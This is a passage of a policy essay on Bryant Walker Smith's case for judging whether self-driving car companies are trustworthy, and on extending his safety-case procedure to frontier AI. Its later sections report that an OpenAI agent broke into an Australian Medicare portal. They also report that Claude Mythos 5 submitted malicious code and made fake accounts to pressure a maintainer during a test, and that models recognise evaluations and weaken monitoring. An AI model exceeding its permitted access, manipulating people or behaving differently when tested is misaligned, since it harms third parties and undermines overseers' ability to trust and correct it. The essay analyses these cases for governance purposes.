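Cruise clearly broke the promise of candour. The crash is weaker evidence that dishonest companies build unsafe cars, because honest engineers could also have built a system that misclassified the impact. The dishonesty did harm after the crash by delaying what regulators and other developers could learn. Smith had assumed that every company would redesign its vehicles to detect what was underneath them. Waymo's cars later killed a cat and then a dog in circumstances that suggested to him that Waymo had not done this. If he is right, Waymo did not meet his condition that a system be safer than the last one to fail.

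An outsider could have found a warning sign in public records. *A Snapshot of Cruise Crash Reporting Transparency* (2023) compared crash databases from NHTSA and the California DMV and identified 39 Cruise crashes in California in July and August 2023. Cruise had reported 31 of them, including seven with injuries, to NHTSA, but they did not appear in the DMV's database. The law may not have required Cruise to report those crashes to the state, so the gap shows a lack of transparency but does not prove that Cruise lied. The comparison was published on October 28, four days after the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

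### Tesla's missing crash data

Smith served as an expert witness for the California DMV in its case against Tesla, according to Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk’s self-driving Tesla lies are finally catching up to him*, so he is not a neutral observer of the company. Tesla had already complained in 2022 that the department was using consultants who had criticised the company, and TimesLIVE's *Tesla gives demo to agency probing self-driving claims* (2022) named Smith as one of them.

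In the California case, the DMV accused Tesla of marketing driver assistance features as if the cars could drive themselves. A judge heard the case in July 2025, and the DMV found that Tesla had violated state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). Tesla argued that its disclaimers tell drivers to supervise the car and that "self-driving" is "aspirational" (WardsAuto, *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe*). Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, replies that developers and regulators, including Tesla, agree that "self-driving" refers to a system whose user does not need to pay attention.

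The missing data came from a different dispute, over a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which requires constant supervision, ran a stop sign, and the car killed one person and seriously injured another. Smith told senators that Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash. An independent computer expert then recovered the data from a module in the car, and Tesla acknowledged that it also had them on its servers. Smith described companies like this as "at best, sloppy", which leaves open whether Tesla hid the data or mismanaged them.

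According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025), Tesla argued that the driver was fully at fault because he was pressing the accelerator and overriding the cruise control, and that no technology on the market in 2019 would have prevented the crash. In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and awarded about $43 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn it or reduce the punitive damages, arguing that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

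The case bears directly on whether outsiders can rely on a company's description of its own records. The jury blamed Tesla for part of the crash, but the verdict is not in itself a finding that Tesla concealed evidence. The case also does not support the claim that companies drive automated vehicles, because Autopilot leaves a human driving. The victims could take Tesla to court only because they were not its customers and had never agreed to arbitration.

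Other cases end before a jury hears the evidence. In September 2026, 凤凰网 reported that Tesla had reached a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine and the Tesla's driver died. The judge had already allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. No public evidence shows that Tesla forced the family to settle, but the settlement meant there was no public trial about the company's safety claims.

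### Waymo's explanation of the San Francisco stoppages

The day after San Francisco's power cut of December 20, 2025, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* gave three possible reasons why Waymo's cars had stalled. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected the remote assistants' suggestions, or Waymo might have had a poor system for handling more requests than its staff could answer.

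Waymo said on December 23 that its cars treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. It said they crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that Saturday, and the spike in requests created a backlog. This explanation is close to Smith's third possibility. He told the senators that Waymo deserved credit for explaining publicly what happened and what it was changing.

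He also faulted Waymo's explanation. The company had designed for individual signal failures but had not considered somewhat wider ones. Yet it described a power cut in one part of one city as "an event of this magnitude", which Smith took as a sign that it still lacked imagination about larger disasters. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), which he wrote with Matthew Wansley, calls for much broader emergency planning. After any such incident, he wants a company to say what it doesn't yet know, how it will reduce similar risks and when it has made the changes. He also wants Waymo's engineers to do more of the talking.

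Waymo is the best example of a company that is honest but wrong. Nobody has shown that it lied about the power cut, but its candour did not prevent the gridlock. The 7,000 crossings count only successes, and to judge how well the system coped, an outsider also needs to know how many cars stalled and for how long.

### What would make an account believable?

A public safety case could reward companies that write well. Uber published a safety report after one of its test vehicles killed a person. In Stanford CIS's *Uber report looks to rebuild goodwill with regulators*, Smith called the report "a good start" but said the company should go further. He prefers analysis that others can check against raw data over what he called "summaries and spin" in Stanford CIS's *Tesla's data collection may help it deflect Autopilot liability*.

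Companies can manipulate data too. California used to judge progress partly by disengagements, when a human takes over from the system. In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, Smith said he could look good by registering in the state and never testing there, or even better by driving easy freeway miles in California and testing elsewhere. His demand for verifiable data therefore works best when outsiders can check the company's figures against a second source. That source was the two crash databases in Cruise's case and the module in the car in Tesla's.

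Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology*, would rely on federal legislation. They worried that a "myopic Robber Baron business philosophy" would erode trust before the technology had time to prove itself. On this view, a company earns trust by how it acts under rules written by others, and its promises add little. Smith agrees that conduct matters, which is why he looks for breaches, and he wants the federal government to do more. But rules, like fixed tests, cover only the hazards their writers foresaw, so a regulator still needs the developer to explain the rest.

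Companies also have good reasons to conceal failures. Feldman (2026), in *Can Corporations Be Trusted*, argues that competition and duties to shareholders can undermine the motives on which voluntary compliance depends. He also sees an advantage in regulating companies, because they care about their reputations, keep records that regulators can monitor, and have no personal autonomy to violate when a regulator takes past conduct into account. That supports Smith's proposal as long as a company loses more by lying than it gains. The two federal penalties cost Cruise $2 million, a small sum for a company hoping to run robotaxis nationwide. Losing its California permits was a much stronger deterrent.

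"Trustworthy" is too vague to be a legal standard on its own. An official could use it to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one, and Tesla's complaint about the DMV's consultants shows that a dispute about a company's character can quickly become one about who is judging it. Rules against specific misconduct are easier to enforce. Filing a false report is a crime, and California prohibits misleading names for driver assistance features. A regulator could enforce these rules without judging a company's general integrity, and could use that vaguer judgement only to decide how much independent evidence to demand.

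Reviewers have to be independent of the company, which Cruise's were not, and skilled enough to find what is missing. When critics questioned whether NHTSA had overstated Autopilot's benefits, Smith said in Stanford CIS's *Agency Might Have Overstated Tesla Autopilot's Safety Impact* that agencies and politicians should also explain what they are doing and why people should believe them. He wants NHTSA to hire "hackers" in the broad sense, people who can take a system apart and question its assumptions. He told senators that the workers in a single McDonald's would easily outnumber the agency's current automated driving team.

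## Could the same approach govern other safety-critical AI?

Smith meant his licensing procedure for more than cars. In the summary of *Developing Danger*, he argues that the case for licensing is strongest where a technological failure would "substantially, irreversibly, and noncompensably" endanger people who don't use the product. He notes that early policy proposals for aerial drones, lethal robots and automated vehicles included special licences. The slides consider only dangers to physical safety, and he adds that the classification depends on where one draws the system's boundaries.

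A delivery drone fits this criterion easily. It can fall on a passer-by who isn't using it, and its operator can say where it flies, how heavy it is and what happens when a motor fails. General-purpose AI is harder to place. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice falls outside the criterion if the person harmed is its user. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands) also falls outside it if the agent corrupts a bank's records, because nobody's physical safety is at stake. A model that helped a criminal make a pathogen would endanger millions of nonusers, but it might have worked as its developer built it. Smith's criterion covers that case only if the safeguards count as part of the system, so that failing to block the request is a technological failure.

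### What Smith says about AI in general

Smith has said much less about general-purpose AI than about cars. In the slides *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI*, Smith (2023) asks whether a developer must prove safety or a regulator must prove danger, and what follows if the answer is uncertain. He also asks whether to focus on the technology or the company. In the slides, he neither answers these questions nor mentions a safety case.

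Smith was more direct that December in a Beijing speech, *How Academia Should Approach AI* (Smith, 2023). He said people should ask whether the companies behind a technology are trustworthy, rather than whether the public trusts the technology. He also called today's chatbots "categorically different" from artificial general intelligence, and said that common fears about AI, from mass murder to mere discomfort, differ radically from each other. These differences are a good reason not to apply his procedure to every concern about AI. An official can ask a developer to show that its model won't help to kill people, but a safety case is a poor way to decide how many jobs a society should automate.

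In 2026, Smith told senators that automated vehicles are an especially visible part of a broader discussion of AI, and that the public will probably focus too many of its hopes and fears about AI on them. In his written replies, his claim about trustworthy companies is broad enough to cover any "particular technology". But he was answering a question about vehicle data, and he did not propose licensing chatbots. Applying his procedure to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, extends his argument.

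IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, argues that neither a language model nor a car's software understands its situation as a person would. The main difference it draws is that a language model may produce nonsense, while a car can kill. Agents have since narrowed that difference, because a language model that can run commands can do damage without anyone acting on what it writes.

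### Three statements from a frontier developer

For a frontier developer, "what we are doing" would cover the models it has built, who can use them, and with which tools and safeguards. It should include models that only the company's own staff use, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report did. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the released Claude Mythos 5. A document tied to product launches would have left out the more capable model.

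The second statement needs an argument, and researchers have worked out what kinds are available. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four:

- the system is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- outside controls, such as monitoring, would stop it;
- it would behave well even though it could do harm;
- credible AI advisers judge it safe.

The first is the easiest to check, since a tester can give a model dangerous tasks and see whether it fails. It also stops working soonest as models improve. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cybersecurity capabilities of any model it had released. The developer of such a model has to rely more on controls and the model's good behaviour, which are harder to prove. Clymer and colleagues call the third kind a "trustworthiness" argument, but they mean the AI system's behaviour, while Smith means the company's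 integrity. A frontier developer would need to show that both the system and the company can be trusted.

Developers already publish much of this material. In a safety framework, a company states in advance which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card describes one model's capabilities, tests and risks, and a risk report gives the company's argument for how large the remaining risk is. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, sets out a threat model and specific pathways to harm. Three days after the report's date, the company corrected it to say that staff had tested the monitoring system by attacking one key component, not the full system. Smith asks for this kind of routine updating, but an outside reader would have had little chance of catching the original error.

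Two laws now require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

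The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice details how to meet these requirements. A developer that signs it sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, and normally has outsiders evaluate the model. The developer publishes a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

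| Instrument | What are you doing? | Why is it reasonably safe? | Why believe you? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | Yes | Yes, in a form the company chooses | Sometimes, through outside tests | Evaluators the company invites |
| Safety frameworks | In general terms | Thresholds and planned safeguards | Little | Mainly the company |
| California's act | Yes, in public | A public summary of the risk assessment | Role of outside evaluators, and a ban on false statements | The attorney general, after the fact |
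| EU act and code | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, to the AI Office | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | The AI Office |

California's act is closer to Smith's proposal in requiring publication, while the EU's rules are closer in having an official read the argument. Neither requires a developer to answer public objections or an official to find the argument reasonable before release. The third statement is the weakest throughout. For example, a developer can comply with California's act even if it reports that outside evaluators played a very small part.

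### OpenAI's email to Australia

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Few companies volunteer that many failures, and Smith would count the disclosure in OpenAI's favour. But the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs the company reviewed and how it chose which cases to publish. One of the incidents also shows that a company can be open with the public but slow to tell the people affected.

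On June 18, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs broke into the government's Medicare statistics portal. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that it reached both public and non-public files. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Australian government had found no evidence that the model accessed personal records. The prime minister said the model had also written files to an internal server, which OpenAI did not confirm in its published account.

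The timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) shows two separate failures. The first was a failure of supervision, because OpenAI didn't discover the breach until mid-August and so could not have told anyone for about two months. The second was a failure of candour, because it then waited nearly four weeks before emailing a public government inbox on September 10. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Australia's prime minister said disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

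The government was slow too. Bot Mutiny reported that its staff read the email the next day but did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra. A promise to disclose failures therefore needs a named recipient and a deadline. California's act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a breach that injured nobody would probably not meet its definition. Any report would also go to California's emergency services office rather than to an agency in Canberra.

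### Tests that the model recognises

A model is aligned if it reliably acts as its developers intend, within the limits they set. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as very low in the model's system card, and it corrected a summary that had mistakenly said "low". In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos 5 had taken actions against real people during a cybersecurity test.

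In the test, the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

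Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses on the same day in October. This is better than Cruise's reliance on a law firm it had hired, although AISI was also explaining a failure in its own test setup. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company was candid, but a few weeks of testing by another organization had undermined its earlier confidence.

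In November, Anthropic again rated the risk as low, this time for Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), the model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in one test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The lower rate may therefore mean that Mythos 5.2 is more restrained, or that it is better at detecting when its restraint is being tested.

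Suppose a tester runs 1,000 trials and sees no misbehaviour. The same 3/n bound that applies to crash-free miles puts the rate of misbehaviour below 0.3%. If the model identified 960 of those trials as possible tests, and only the other 40 show how it acts in ordinary use, the bound rises to 7.5%. This higher figure is pessimistic, because a model can identify a possible test and still behave as it would in ordinary use.

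A safety case would have to establish whether it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's reviewers, using tools that read the model's internal states, found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Yet the system card contains little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic met Smith's demand for candour by disclosing the weakness in its evidence, but it left a gap in the argument for safety. Under Smith's procedure, a regulator could have required the company to address that gap before release.

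When tests are unreliable, developers can fall back on monitoring, typically by having one model review another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. But AISI finds that several properties that make such monitoring work are weakening. This affects Smith's third statement as well as his second, because a company cannot be candid about behaviour it failed to see.

### Where driving is a poor guide

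General-purpose models have no equivalent of the human crash rate. Comparison with a human can still work for a single act. For example, a careful human researcher asked about Australian health costs would not have run commands on a government server. For catastrophic misuse, a developer can ask how much its model adds to what a criminal could already do with older models and a search engine. The answer measures the increase in risk but doesn't determine how much is acceptable, and many small increases can add up. Smith sets no threshold for cars either, but the lack of one is more serious for general-purpose models because there will be no crash statistics to judge them by later.

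A robotaxi company can restrict its cars to certain streets, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, but the model's developer can still set some limits. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, and each could have its own safety case covering its users, tools and safeguards. A regulator could also first approve a model only for work without internet access, much as the DMV might restrict Company X to daylight. These limits have to be technical, because Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of AISI's test. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

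Deliberate misuse weakens statistical evidence further. Crashes are roughly random, so a fault that appears once in a million trips will rarely hurt anyone, but an attacker looks for the one request in a million that defeats a safeguard and then repeats it. Driving is a partial precedent, because Smith says a credible safety case must plan for attacks and warns about people who use "cars and computers" as weapons. For a frontier model, that planning would need to be a large part of the case. Evaluators would have to keep attacking the safeguards after release, because the failure of past attacks is weak evidence that future ones will fail.

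Some of the resulting evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting past a safeguard against biological weapons. This is a stronger reason for secrecy than protecting trade secrets, because disclosure would hurt the public. California's act allows redactions for public safety and requires the developer to describe and justify them. A developer could publish its claims and the structure of its argument, give the dangerous details to a government evaluator, and let the evaluator publish its verdict. This would preserve an independent check but lose much of Smith's public exchange, since a university group can't object to a test it has never seen. The evaluator would need its own right of access to the developer's models, so that the developer could not punish a critical verdict by withholding the next one.

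Models also change faster than a public procedure can easily follow. Anthropic released Mythos 5 by June and Mythos 5.2 in November, with another version in between. A full round of comments and replies on one version could end after the next was ready. The best answer is Smith's idea of a case that covers the whole product lifecycle, with a new round only when a model gains a dangerous capability or loses a safeguard. Someone other than the developer would have to decide when that had happened.

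Finally, nobody could compensate the victims of a pandemic the way a company can, at least in part, compensate an injured pedestrian. The promise to fix failures that Smith asks of developers would do little there, as would liability and after-the-fact penalties. This objection supports his licensing procedure, because he requires approval in advance for harm that is irreversible and can't be compensated. But it counts against relying on the company's record, since a developer that has never caused a catastrophe may only have been lucky. Approval would also have to come earlier than it does for cars. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing past training and evaluation activity, Bot Mutiny reported, and Mythos 5 attacked a software project during a test. A licence required only before a model is sold would have prevented neither, so the regulator would have to approve the conditions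 under which a developer trains and tests a dangerous model, starting with whether the model can reach the internet.
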